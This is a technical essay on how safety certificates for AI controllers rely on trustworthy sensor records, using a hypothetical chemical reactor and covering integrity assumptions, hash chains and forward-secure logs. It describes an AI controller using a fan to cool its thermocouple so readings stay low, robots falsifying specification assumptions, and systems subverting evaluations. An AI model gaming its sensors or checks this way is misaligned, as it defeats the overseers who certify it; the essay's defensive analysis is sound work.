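# Tamper-evident records and hardware attestation as trusted assumptions in safety certification

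## What a safety certificate takes from its instruments

A safety certificate is a statement, backed by a proof or a numerical bound, that a system meets a safety specification under listed assumptions. When the system acts on the physical world, some of those assumptions concern measurements, such as the temperature in a vessel or the position of a valve. If a measurement is wrong, the system can be dangerous even though the proof is correct. Computer security offers two families of techniques for protecting measurements. Tamper-evident records let a reader detect alteration afterwards but do not prevent it. Hardware attestation lets a device give a remote party signed evidence of its identity and software. A safety certificate that relies on either technique also depends on that technique's own assumptions.

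### Guaranteed-safe AI

Aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices already go through strict safety certification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes holding the most safety-critical AI systems to standards at least as strict, and calls a family of approaches to doing so "guaranteed-safe AI". It defines such a system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee made from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The proof verifier checks that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, and produces a proof that outsiders can audit. (The paper calls it just the "verifier", but that word means something else in computer security.) The definition also requires the world model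 to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible.

The guarantee can be a proof that the system meets the specification for every input, or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The weakest form that Dalrymple and colleagues accept is an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its priorities. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, runs a £59m programme called *Safeguarded AI*, which currently asks applicants for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Ammann's programme thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* and revised in May 2026, names industrial process control as a possible application. One arrangement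 she describes has a main controller, a monitor that runs alongside it and a backup controller, and the certificate covers their combined behaviour.

The words "relative to the world model" carry a great deal of weight here. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the step from the model to the real plant as an implication:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

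Here m is the model, x is the data engineers used to build or check it, w is the real system, and e is the conditions it meets in operation. All four together are written u. Ĝ is the guarantee proved of the model, G is the corresponding claim about the real system, and A is the set of assumptions joining them. The proof establishes only Ĝ. If A is false, the proof still holds for m but supports no conclusion about w.

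Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance and extracted 423 assumptions, which they labelled by subject. Of the labels, 53.8% concerned modelling and 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. They take the low share for sensing as a sign that many analyses presuppose accurate sensing without stating it. They excluded research on the security of such systems, so the survey cannot show which assumptions specialists in tampering state. But leaving the assumption of accurate sensing unstated looks common among people who prove controllers safe.

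Aviation gives some idea of what can happen when a safety case trusts its sensors. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps and find that guaranteed-safe AI addresses three of them: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements, and verification. They report that failed verification has caused no accident of a modern aircraft. The problems have come from requirements that missed a hazard, which can result from a poor description of the environment, and they count the sensors and their failure modes as part of that environment. Their example is MCAS, the software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the nose down based on a single angle-of-attack sensor. The designers had not dealt with a fault in that sensor, and two airliners crashed. Those faults were accidental, but an attacker can look for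 a sensor whose failure nobody planned for, so the aviation record probably understates the problem.

### A reactor that must stay below 150 °C

An AI controller heats a chemical reactor. The safety specification requires only that the contents stay below 150 °C. The controller proposes heating in five-minute blocks, each with a proof that the block is safe. The heater gets power only if the verifier accepts the proof. Otherwise, a simple backup controller cuts the heating and turns on the cooling.

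Suppose, with invented figures, that the world model contains two numbers. The reading (the value that the sensor reports) is within e = 2 °C of the true temperature, and the contents never warm faster than r = 3 °C per minute, with the heat of the reaction included. Write R for the reading, a for its age in minutes and t for the length of the block. By the end of the block the contents can be no hotter than

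R + e + r(a + t)

and the proof consists of showing that this is below 150. For a reading taken just now and a five-minute block, the condition is R + 2 + 15 < 150, so the heater may run whenever R is under 133 °C.

R passes through several devices before it reaches the proof verifier. A thermocouple, a junction of two different metals, produces a small voltage that depends on temperature, about 41 millionths of a volt per degree for the common type K. An amplifier enlarges the voltage. A stray 0.8 millivolts at its input would shift the reading by about 20 °C. A converter turns the voltage into digits, and a microcontroller turns the digits into degrees and attaches the time. A signing chip then adds a digital signature. From this point on, the reading is a measurement record, which is a stored reading with its time, source and any signature. A gateway, an ordinary networked computer in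 the plant, forwards the record to a log, and the computer that runs the proof verifier fetches it from there.

Besides the heater, the controller runs the stirrer, the cooling jacket and a fan close to the vessel wall where the thermocouple sits, so it can cool the thermocouple much more than the contents. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the worry that a system trained on human feedback might take control of the reward mechanism instead of doing what people want. A controller trained for throughput could likewise arrive at fan settings that keep the reading low, without anyone intending it. Outsiders and the plant's own operator might gain from a false record, but the certified system itself could also cause one.

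Dalrymple and colleagues offer a way to include uncertainty about the world model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The reactor goes through 288 blocks a day. If each block is one step and ε is one in ten thousand, the bound is about 97% for a day and 42% for a month. This calculation makes sense for wear and electrical noise, where ε can be estimated from experience. Deliberate tampering has no stable frequency to estimate, because the attacker chooses when to act. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a world model's assumptions may hold only part of the time, and want the relevant parts of the model open to auditing or monitoring while the system runs.

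### The trusted base

Computer security has long called the set of parts on which a claim depends the trusted computing base. Nibaldi (1979), in *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, defined it as all the access control mechanisms of an operating system. These mechanisms had to mediate every access to data, protect themselves from interference, and be simple enough to be shown correct. This approach saves a lot of effort, because a proof that the base works implies that the rest of the system also follows the protection policy, however badly it was written.

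The US Department of Defense (1985) adopted the idea of a trusted computing base in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book, and applied it to all protection mechanisms in hardware, firmware and software. Designers were to keep the base as simple as its job allowed, and nobody should have to trust anything outside it. In this usage, a part is "trusted" if a claim depends on it. The part may still be unreliable, in which case the claim may be unsupported.

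Both definitions cover only the computer. Nibaldi expressly excluded physical, personnel and communications measures. The Department of Defense noted that the trusted computing base enforces a policy correctly only if administrators enter correct parameters, such as a user's clearance. It defined data integrity as agreement with the source documents, free of alteration or destruction. Data that reproduces an error in a source document therefore meets this definition, as long as it was copied accurately and not altered afterwards.

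The trusted base of a safety certificate is everything whose failure would leave the conclusion unsupported, whether or not the proof mentions it. For the reactor, this includes the specification, the world model, the proof verifier, the computer it runs on, the thermocouple, its wiring and the amplifier. The proof verifier is perhaps the easiest of these to get right. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point to a checker for the Metamath proof language that takes only 300 lines of Python. They would allow AI to write both the program and its proof, but never the checker. Ammann expects that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the chips, so the hardware stays in the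 trusted base too.

Cryptography can remove components from the trusted base. If the signing chip signs every record and the receiving computer checks the signature, a corrupt gateway can no longer change a temperature unnoticed. It can still hold records back or deliver old ones, so it remains in the trusted base for delivery.

### Hashes, authentication codes, signatures and key certificates

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one digit of a recorded temperature produces a very different fingerprint, and for a sound hash function there is no known practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. If a plant publishes the hash of its day's records each evening, later edits to those records can be detected. But computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who can replace both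 the records and the stored hash can make them match.

A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key that sender and receiver share. The chip computes a short tag from the record and the key, and the receiver repeats the computation and checks that the tags match. A forger without the key can only guess the tag. But the receiver has the key and could have produced the tag, so a MAC is of little use to a regulator who suspects the receiver.

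Digital signatures remove that difficulty by using two keys. The chip signs each record with a private key, which it should never release. Anyone, including the regulator, can check the signature with the matching public key, which is of no practical help in forging one. In most schemes the chip signs a hash of the record, because the hash is short. A valid signature establishes only that something with the private key signed exactly these bytes.

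The regulator still needs to know whose public key it is. A key certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer such as the chip's manufacturer, that a public key belongs to the chip with a given serial number. It is unrelated to a safety certificate. To check it, the regulator needs the issuer's public key, which may come with a key certificate from another issuer, and so on up to a root key that the regulator accepted in advance. Every issuer in the chain becomes part of the trusted base.

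The mathematics underneath these instruments is also a live concern in December 2026. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported a joint statement by three US agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". A day later, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He declined to identify the algorithms, so the public does not know whether they include any signature scheme. The National Security Agency, one of the three US agencies, wants a faster move to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*,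 found the advice surprising because those algorithms are all relatively new.

### Five properties of a record

People who call a record "secure" or "authentic" may have any of five properties in mind.

| Property | Meaning for a reactor record | What cryptography contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | The bytes are the ones the chip signed | A MAC or signature exposes any change |
| From the named device | The chip on this reactor produced it | A signature with a key certificate, while the private key stays secret |
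| Fresh | It is current, and no old copy replayed | Protection for a counter, time or random challenge in the signed data, which the reader must then check |
| Complete | No record is missing from the series | Signed sequence numbers expose gaps; a log with independent witnesses can expose deletions |
| True of the world | The contents were at that temperature, within the stated error | Nothing |

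The first two properties can hold while the reactor overheats, for example when a reading is not fresh. A new reading of 130 °C passes the check, since 130 + 2 + 15 = 147. Five minutes later, the contents may be at 147 °C when a corrupt gateway delivers the same record again, and the record's signature is still valid. If the check ignores the record's age, the second block also passes and the contents may reach 162 °C. Including the age in the formula (a = 5) gives a bound of 162 °C, so the proof verifier rejects the block.

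A missing record can cause harm much earlier. Engineers would probably estimate the fastest warming rate, r, from the records of past runs. Suppose someone has deleted the records of the runs in which the contents warmed fastest, so the engineers estimate r as 3 °C per minute when it is really 4. Every remaining record is genuine, but a reading just under 133 °C now permits a block that may start at almost 135 °C and end at almost 155 °C.

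Truth is the hardest of the five, because the signing chip signs whatever number reaches it. Let the fan cool the thermocouple until it reports 120 °C while the contents are at 140. The check gives 137 and passes, and after five minutes at full heat the contents may be at 155 °C. The record was unaltered, came from the right chip, was seconds old and had no gaps around it. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026)

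 makes the same point about physical machines in general: checking a program against the right specification does not make it safe if it starts from a wrong account of the state of things. Tegmark and Omohundro put "provably valid sensors" on their list of open research problems. Someone might hack a single video camera and alter its stream, they observe, whereas several sensors can give overlapping information that others can check for consistency. How much confidence such checks add was something they wanted a formal framework to quantify.

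## Listing what the proof assumes about its measurements

The proof that a heating block is safe contains a number R and an inequality linking R to the temperature of the contents. The proof doesn't include the thermocouple's wiring or the gateway, but the inequality can hold only if every device between the vessel and the proof verifier works correctly. The inequality is therefore a good place to start looking for integrity assumptions, which are claims that nothing has altered some part of the path from a physical quantity to its stored record, or fed it false input.

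### The observation equation

Control theorists usually describe a sensor with an observation equation:

y = h(x) + v, with |v| ≤ e

Here x is the true state of the system, h(x) is the reading a perfect sensor would give, y is the actual reading, v is the error and e is the largest error allowed. For the reactor, x is the temperature of the contents, h(x) = x and e is 2 °C.

The limit on the error v is a premise of the safety proof. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) proves that a controller can keep a system inside a safe region using imperfect measurements of its state, but the theorem introduces the error limit with the words "further assume". *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) explains that, given this limit, the controller must choose actions that are safe for every state that could have produced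 a given measurement. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) continues this approach and guarantees the safety of the true system when the controller has only an estimate of its state. These theorems protect against errors up to the limit, but not against larger ones.

Other proofs assume that the error follows a probability distribution. *Learning Dynamics under Environmental Constraints via Measurement-Induced Bundle Structures* (2025) assumes that the probability of an error larger than η is at most exp(−η²/2s²), where s sets the typical size of the noise. If s is 0.5 °C, an error above 2 °C has a probability of at most about one in 3,000. An error above 20 °C has a probability of at most about 10⁻³⁴⁷, yet a stray 0.8 millivolts at the amplifier's input would cause an error of about that size. The formula may describe electrical noise very well, but it does not limit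 the errors a person can cause by feeding a voltage into the wire.

The equation also compresses a long path into one symbol. Let T be the temperature of the contents and T₁ the temperature of the thermocouple junction. T₂ is the temperature to which the voltage on the wire corresponds, T₃ the same after the amplifier, and T₄ the number that the microcontroller calculates. R is the number that the proof verifier finally uses. Then

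|R − T| ≤ |T₁ − T| + |T₂ − T₁| + |T₃ − T₂| + |T₄ − T₃| + |R − T₄|

and the error stays within 2 °C if the five terms on the right add up to no more than 2. The engineers might allow 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 °C for the first four (again, invented figures). Nothing is left for the fifth, so the digital part of the path must deliver exactly the number that the microcontroller produced. The amplifier's 0.3 °C corresponds to about 12 millionths of a volt.

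The proof also needs an allowance for disagreement between clocks. The bound R + e + r(a + t) uses the age of the reading, a, which the proof verifier gets by subtracting the time on the record from the time on its own clock. If the clocks disagree so that a record looks two minutes younger than it is, the bound is 6 °C too low. Allowing for a disagreement of ten seconds would add half a degree to the bound and so lower the limit for heating from 133 °C to 132.5 °C.

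### Ten assumptions for the reactor

To find the assumptions, the engineers trace each measured number in the proof back to the physical quantity, noting every device, program and file that could change the number. For each one, they write down what must be true for the inequality to hold. They can test whether an assumption belongs on the list by making it false in a simulation and changing nothing else. If the proof verifier still accepts the block and the simulated contents exceed 150 °C, the proof depends on that assumption.

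Different people should write the world model and the simulation. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a work on security software written by AI agents, warns that an agent that writes both a program and its tests can make the same wrong assumption in both, so the tests pass anyway. Likewise, if both the world model and the simulation leave out the fan's effect on the thermocouple, the test will not reveal the omission.

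The reactor's proof uses two measured numbers, the live reading R and the fastest warming rate r, which engineers estimated from past runs. Tracing both numbers from measurement to their use in the proof gives ten assumptions.

| | Part of the path | Assumption | Can the controller make it false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Contents and junction | No part of the contents differs from the junction by more than 0.8 °C | Yes, with the fan or by stopping the stirrer |
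| A2 | Thermocouple and wiring | The voltage at the amplifier matches the junction's temperature to within 0.5 °C | Possibly, through electrical noise from the stirrer motor |
| A3 | Amplifier and its terminals | They add an error of at most 0.3 °C | Possibly, if waste heat reaches their cabinet |
| A4 | Converter and microcontroller | They run the intended program and add an error of at most 0.4 °C | Only with access to their software |
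| A5 | Clocks | The microcontroller and the proof verifier agree on the time to within ten seconds | Only with access to a time source |
| A6 | Signing chip | It signs only this microcontroller's records, and nobody else has its key | Only if it can send the chip data |
| A7 | Gateway | It forwards every record from every run | Yes, if it can reach the gateway over the network |
| A8 | Log | It keeps every record, and the engineers used them all | Yes, if it can delete records |
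| A9 | Proof verifier's computer | It checks the signature with the right public key and uses the signed temperature and time | Only with access to that computer |
| A10 | Past runs | A1 to A6 held then too, and the runs included the fastest possible warming | Yes, if it controlled the reactor during those runs |

A3 is easy to miss on a diagram of the equipment. A thermocouple's voltage depends on the difference in temperature between the junction and the terminals at the other end, so the instrument needs a second sensor to measure the terminals' temperature. If the terminals warm by 10 °C and the second sensor does not detect it, the reading is 10 °C too low.

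A4 covers ordinary mistakes as well as tampering. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) notes that NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used Imperial units where another expected metric. A signature on a temperature in the wrong units would still be valid.

The gateway is on the list only because of the old records. The age term in the bound already protects against delay in the live reading, although the gateway can still shut the heater down by withholding readings. Nothing similar protects r if records of the fastest runs are missing.

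### What verified software takes for granted

People who prove software correct have been making such lists for years. One of the best known is for seL4, an operating-system kernel (the part with full control of the hardware) whose developers proved that its C code meets its specification. *What the Proofs Assume* says the seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it runs within its operating conditions. The proof also assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel are correct, and that any devices that can write to memory directly are absent or well behaved. The developers advise anyone concerned about the proof to consider these assumptions first.

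Even a careful list may be incomplete. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) describes a proof, finished in 2012, that seL4 prevents unwanted information flows between partitions. The proof came with a warning that if the kernel were moved to a new platform, a processor register that the kernel never read might still leak information. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the platform for which the kernel had already been verified. The processor model omitted the relevant state because the kernel never used it. A world model of a reactor could similarly omit the draught around the thermocouple, because nobody needs it to calculate how fast the contents warm.

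Sometimes the missing assumption is so basic that nobody thinks to write it down. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of formal models that implicitly assumed a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. Row-hammer attacks violate this assumption by repeatedly accessing one row of memory, which changes bits in neighbouring rows.

The best evidence on where such assumptions fail is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* by Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017). They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data on several machines and have machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The researchers found none in the protocols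 that the proofs covered, although they had spent more than eight months looking there as well.

Several of these bugs have counterparts at the reactor. Chapar's servers accepted duplicate packets, so a copy of an old update could overwrite a newer value, much as an old temperature record could be accepted as current. After a crash, Verdi treated a snapshot it failed to open as one that didn't exist. It could then answer as if the earlier operations had never happened, which is a failure of completeness. Two bugs in IronFleet's tools could let incorrect programs pass verification.

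The buggy components typically had only a few hundred lines of code, and Fonseca and colleagues' testing kit for these components detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the bugs were accidental, so the proportions may not carry over to a plant under attack. Still, the results are a reason to test where verified and unverified parts meet, which for the reactor means most of the path from the vessel to the proof verifier.

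In a more recent example, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes using an AI agent to try to break a compression program that other AI agents had written and verified in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. About 105 million test runs revealed no memory errors in the verified code, but they did reveal one in the Lean runtime, on which every compiled Lean program depends, and a way to crash an unverified archive reader.

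The proof checker can fail too. In July 2026, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a flaw that let a malicious program make the checker accept any theorem, even a false one. An independent checker did not have this flaw, but it had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both. The reactor's AI controller supplies its own proofs, so the proof verifier has to reject proofs designed to exploit its flaws as well as proofs with accidental errors.

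AI has made proofs easy enough to produce that choosing what to prove may now be the harder part. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) discusses OSS-Verify, a project in which an AI agent proved that test programs for 123 open-source libraries never crash. The paper's own example is a library whose test program reads from a data stream once. The proof of that program is correct, but a client that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream makes the library read 16 bytes past the end. A proof about the reactor has a similar gap if it covers only an undisturbed thermocouple.

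Even with a proof, someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that guaranteed-safe AI therefore only moves the problem, and that the time would be better spent modelling threats directly. However, the searches of verified systems found very few faults in the parts that the proofs covered, so reviewers can concentrate on the rest. Drawing up the ten assumptions is itself a form of threat modelling, and the proof shows which numbers matter.

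### Sensors in the environment model

The description of the environment that Bloomfield and Rushby ask for includes how often each sensor failure occurs as well as what form it takes. The reactor's single observation equation then becomes a family of equations:

y = hₘ(x) + v, with |v| ≤ eₘ

where m is the mode that the sensor is in. A normal thermocouple has an error of up to 2 °C. One that has worked loose might read up to 20 °C low.

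If the engineers want every block to stay safe even when a thermocouple works loose, the condition becomes R + 20 + 15 < 150, and the heater may run only below 115 °C. Otherwise, they can estimate how often thermocouples work loose and add that frequency to the stated risk. In civil aviation, they would not always have this choice, because no single fault is allowed to cause a catastrophic failure, as Bloomfield and Rushby note.

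Adding failure modes weakens the assumption without removing it. The certificate then holds even when the thermocouple's reading is wrong, as long as the thermocouple fails only in the listed ways.

Learned perception makes the list harder to write. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that assurance needs an accurate model of the world, but nobody can assure the accuracy of a model built by a machine-learned perception system. Physics and calibration can justify an error limit of 2 °C for a thermocouple. It is much less clear what would justify an error limit for a neural network that judges the state of a reaction from video. One solution is to define safety by a few simple external quantities, such as temperatures, flows and pressures, and have a separate guard enforce the limits. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this reduces what the sensors have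 to measure. It also gives the engineers fewer integrity assumptions to defend.

### How false records limit a numerical guarantee

Let H be the event that the contents reach 150 °C at some time during the certified period, and let A mean that all ten assumptions hold throughout it. H can happen with A true or with A false, so

P(H) = P(H and A) + P(H and not A) ≤ P(H and A) + P(not A)

The last step works because "H and not A" cannot be more likely than "not A" alone. The safety proof limits only the first term.

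Suppose the proof limits the chance of harm when the records are true to one in a million, and the chance that the records are false is one in a thousand. The bound on harm is then 0.000001 + 0.001 = 0.001001. Tightening the proof's limit to one in a billion would reduce the bound only to 0.001000001, while halving the chance of false records would reduce it to 0.000501.

Even a well-run plant could reach a figure of one in a thousand. The chance that at least one assumption fails is at most the sum of their individual chances, whether or not the failures are independent. Ten assumptions that each fail with probability one in ten thousand can therefore together account for the full one in a thousand. All the figures must refer to the same period, because a yearly chance of tampering cannot be added directly to a risk per heating block.

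Ord and colleagues use the exact form of this calculation for reports on possible catastrophes:

P(H) = P(H | A) P(A) + P(H | not A) P(not A)

where A now means that the report's argument is sound. In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

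At the reactor, the total risk depends on P(H | not A), the probability of overheating when the records are false. If it were one in a thousand, the total risk would be about two in a million, far below the bound. Such a low probability might be realistic for random faults, many of which make the reading too high or too erratic to pass. But someone who falsifies records to keep the heater running will make the reading too low when it matters. P(H | not A) could then be close to one, and the simple bound would be close to the true risk.

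### Assumptions that the controller can make false

A1 can be false from the first day because a fitter installed the thermocouple badly, so that it reads 5 °C low whatever the controller does. This is an error in the world model, and calibration might find it before the reactor starts. A1 can also become false when the controller turns on the fan. That failure depends on the controller's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, and may never show up in a calibration.

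Researchers in reactive synthesis, where a program constructs a controller from a specification, know the second problem well. The specification usually has the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold", which is satisfied whenever the assumptions are false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured, and who can therefore keep the promise by injuring a player.

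Synthesis tools do find such solutions. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) used a tool called slugs to generate a strategy for moving a robot back and forth between two corners of a small maze. The specification assumed that a moving obstacle in the maze would also keep visiting two corners of its own. The strategy allowed the robot to park permanently in one of the obstacle's corners. This made the assumption false, so the robot formally met its specification without continuing to move between its own two corners.

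The reactor's controller has the same loophole because it can use the fan to make the readings inaccurate. The statement "if the readings are accurate, the contents stay below 150 °C" would then be true even if the contents got hotter than that.

*Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls an assumption "ensurable" if no strategy of the controller can make it false. Bloem and colleagues describe how to check this by swapping the roles and asking whether the environment can make the assumptions hold whatever the system does. They consider the condition rather strong, and many useful assumptions will fail it. To check this for the reactor, the engineers would go through every combination of outputs the controller can command and every computer it can reach. The last column of the table is a first attempt at this.

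When an assumption fails the check, Majumdar and colleagues would require the controller to always leave the environment able to meet that assumption. Their method deals with assumptions that something will keep happening, such as the obstacle's visits. The requirement is too weak for A1, which has to hold whenever the proof verifier relies on a reading. A controller could meet the requirement by leaving accurate readings possible later, yet overheat the vessel in the meantime.

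A better remedy is to put the fan into the world model. Let f be the fan's highest setting over the last few minutes, from 0 for off to 1 for full speed, and suppose experiments show that it cools the thermocouple by at most 20f °C relative to the contents. The condition for a five-minute block becomes

R + 2 + 20f + 15 < 150

With the fan off, the limit is still 133 °C. With the fan at full speed, it falls to 113 °C, and the false reading of 120 °C that passed before now gives 157 and fails. Using the fan is now a disadvantage for a controller whose goal is more heat. The proof now relies on the figure of 20 °C and on the fan never running faster than its recorded setting, and the engineers can test both. They could also stop the controller from operating the fan.

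### Naming the excluded abilities

For assumptions that depend on the policy, there is no single P(not A) to put into the bound, and testing may not give a useful value. Suppose the engineers run 10,000 test blocks and find no tampering. By a standard statistical rule, the tampering rate is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. But if just 100 of those blocks ran close enough to the temperature limit for tampering to be advantageous, the tests show only that the rate under those conditions is below about 3%. A plant under pressure to produce more might run close to the limit all day.

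Even this calculation assumes that the policy behaves the same in tests and in operation. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system might detect features specific to the test environment and act to subvert the evaluation. Human behaviour can also change. In their example, a self-driving car has a good safety record, but its assessment stops being valid because other drivers learn to drive more aggressively around it. An operator who learns which records a certificate depends on could adapt in a similar way.

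Murray and van Oorschot call putting probabilities on a security proof's assumptions "necessarily fraught" without large amounts of data, but Ord and colleagues argue that even crude estimates can change how people see a risk calculation. A rough guess of one in a thousand is useful for showing a plant manager that one in a million is not the real risk, but printing that guess in a certificate as if someone had measured it would be misleading.

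The certificate can instead state which abilities it excludes. Murray and van Oorschot describe a definition of security that many academics favour: a system is secure if it withstands every attack feasible for attackers with specified powers. Applied to the reactor, the claim would be that for every policy and every outsider without the listed abilities,

P(H) ≤ P(H and A) + P(random faults)

where the last term covers wear, noise and other failures that maintenance records can support. With one in a million for the proof and one in ten thousand for random faults, the bound is about one in ten thousand. The excluded abilities might include changing the microcontroller's program, extracting the signing key, and cooling the thermocouple by any means other than the fan. If someone turns out to have one of them, the certificate gives no bound at all.

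This arrangement creates what Murray and van Oorschot call a moral hazard, since the easiest way to make a proof work is to assume a weaker attacker. They recommend keeping assumptions about attackers separate from assumptions about how hardware behaves and from those the operator controls, such as whether the fan is connected to the controller. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), which covers a security system that runs on seL4, numbers nine assumptions and separates the six that its main theorem needs from the three that concern the deployment. It also states that the deployed version of seL4 is not the fully verified one.

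The nuclear industry limits the temptation by agreeing on the threat before judging the design. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "design basis threats", the security counterpart of the worst flood or impact that a plant must withstand. For the reactor, the agreed threat might be a contractor with an hour alone beside the vessel. It would then be unacceptable for the proof to assume that nobody can access the thermocouple's wiring, since the contractor could touch it, or distort the sensor's reading from a distance with heat or radio waves.

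## Keeping a log that reveals alteration

The engineers who estimate the reactor's fastest warming rate depend on readings that someone else stored, perhaps a year ago. Two of their ten assumptions are that the gateway forwarded every record (A7) and that the log kept them all (A8). A person can detect a change to a tamper-evident log only if they hold a small piece of information that the log's operator cannot alter. Logging designs differ mainly in what this information is and who has to hold it.

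### Hash chains

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a way to show when a document existed without trusting the company that stamps the date on it. They started from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to slip in an entry later. Their digital version links each timestamp to the previous one. Applied to the reactor in simplified form, with hₙ for the hash of the nth record and ‖ for joining two pieces of data, the links are

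cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁ ‖ hₙ)

where H is the hash function. Every link depends on all the records before it. If someone lowers the temperature in record 500, c₅₀₀ changes, and so does every later link.

The operator can recompute those links too. The alteration is then detectable only if somebody else has kept a later link, such as c₉₀₀, because the recomputed chain no longer leads to it. Haber and Stornetta therefore had the timestamping service give each customer a signed certificate containing the link to the previous request, and later tell that customer who made the next one. A sceptic can follow the chain from customer to customer and compare certificates. According to Haber and Stornetta, the only fraud left is to prepare a fake chain longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

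Publishing the links makes that fraud much harder. The company Surety has done this since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs of Haber with the current hash circled in the New York Times. Anyone who wanted to change an older record undetected would also have to change library copies of the newspaper.

A hash published on Monday shows that the records behind it existed by then, but the records could still be invented. A forger might well write an uneventful night's readings before the night begins. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) gives the general rule that a document can show it was created after some moment only by including something nobody could have predicted before then. For instance, a regulator could publish a new random number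 every minute, and the signing chip could include the latest one in each record.

Checking one reading in a hash chain can take a lot of data, because an auditor needs the hash of every record between that reading and a published link. At one reading a second, a year's chain has about 31.5 million hashes of 32 bytes each, so the check could take a gigabyte.

### Keys that change after every entry

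A chain also leaves the newest records exposed. If the gateway sends out its latest link at midnight, someone who breaks in at five in the afternoon can rewrite the whole day. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, deal with this case, in which a logging machine contacts a trusted machine only now and then. The two machines start with a shared secret key, A₀. For entry j, the logging machine computes

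Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁ ‖ entryⱼ)

Zⱼ = MAC of Yⱼ under the key Aⱼ

Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

Here Y is a hash chain and Z is the tag that authenticates it. (The full scheme also encrypts the entries.) As soon as the machine has written the entry, it overwrites Aⱼ with Aⱼ₊₁. An intruder who arrives after entry t finds only the key Aₜ₊₁. To forge a tag for an older entry, the intruder would have to run the hash function backwards. Cryptographers call this forward integrity. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can recompute every key and check the whole log.

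Schneier and Kelsey also describe the limits of any scheme of this type. After a break-in, the intruder controls what the machine logs. The trusted machine can detect deleted entries only if the logging machine eventually contacts it. Preventing deletion takes something like a write-once disk or a paper printout, and they mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. An intruder who gets in before the machine has replaced the current key can also alter the latest entry. The owner has to decide how often the two machines should be in contact, based on how often they expect break-ins.

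At the reactor, this scheme would protect the morning's records from an outsider or an AI controller that gained access to the gateway at noon. A plant operator who holds A₀ could still alter them undetected, because anyone with A₀ can compute all the later keys. The regulator would therefore have to hold A₀ instead.

### Merkle trees

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a log for an operator whom nobody trusts at any stage. It uses a Merkle tree, in which hashes are combined in pairs until only one is left. With eight records, numbered 0 to 7, the tree is

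h₀₁ = H(h₀ ‖ h₁), and likewise h₂₃, h₄₅ and h₆₇

h₀₁₂₃ = H(h₀₁ ‖ h₂₃), and likewise h₄₅₆₇

root₈ = H(h₀₁₂₃ ‖ h₄₅₆₇)

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed summary of the whole log is a checkpoint.

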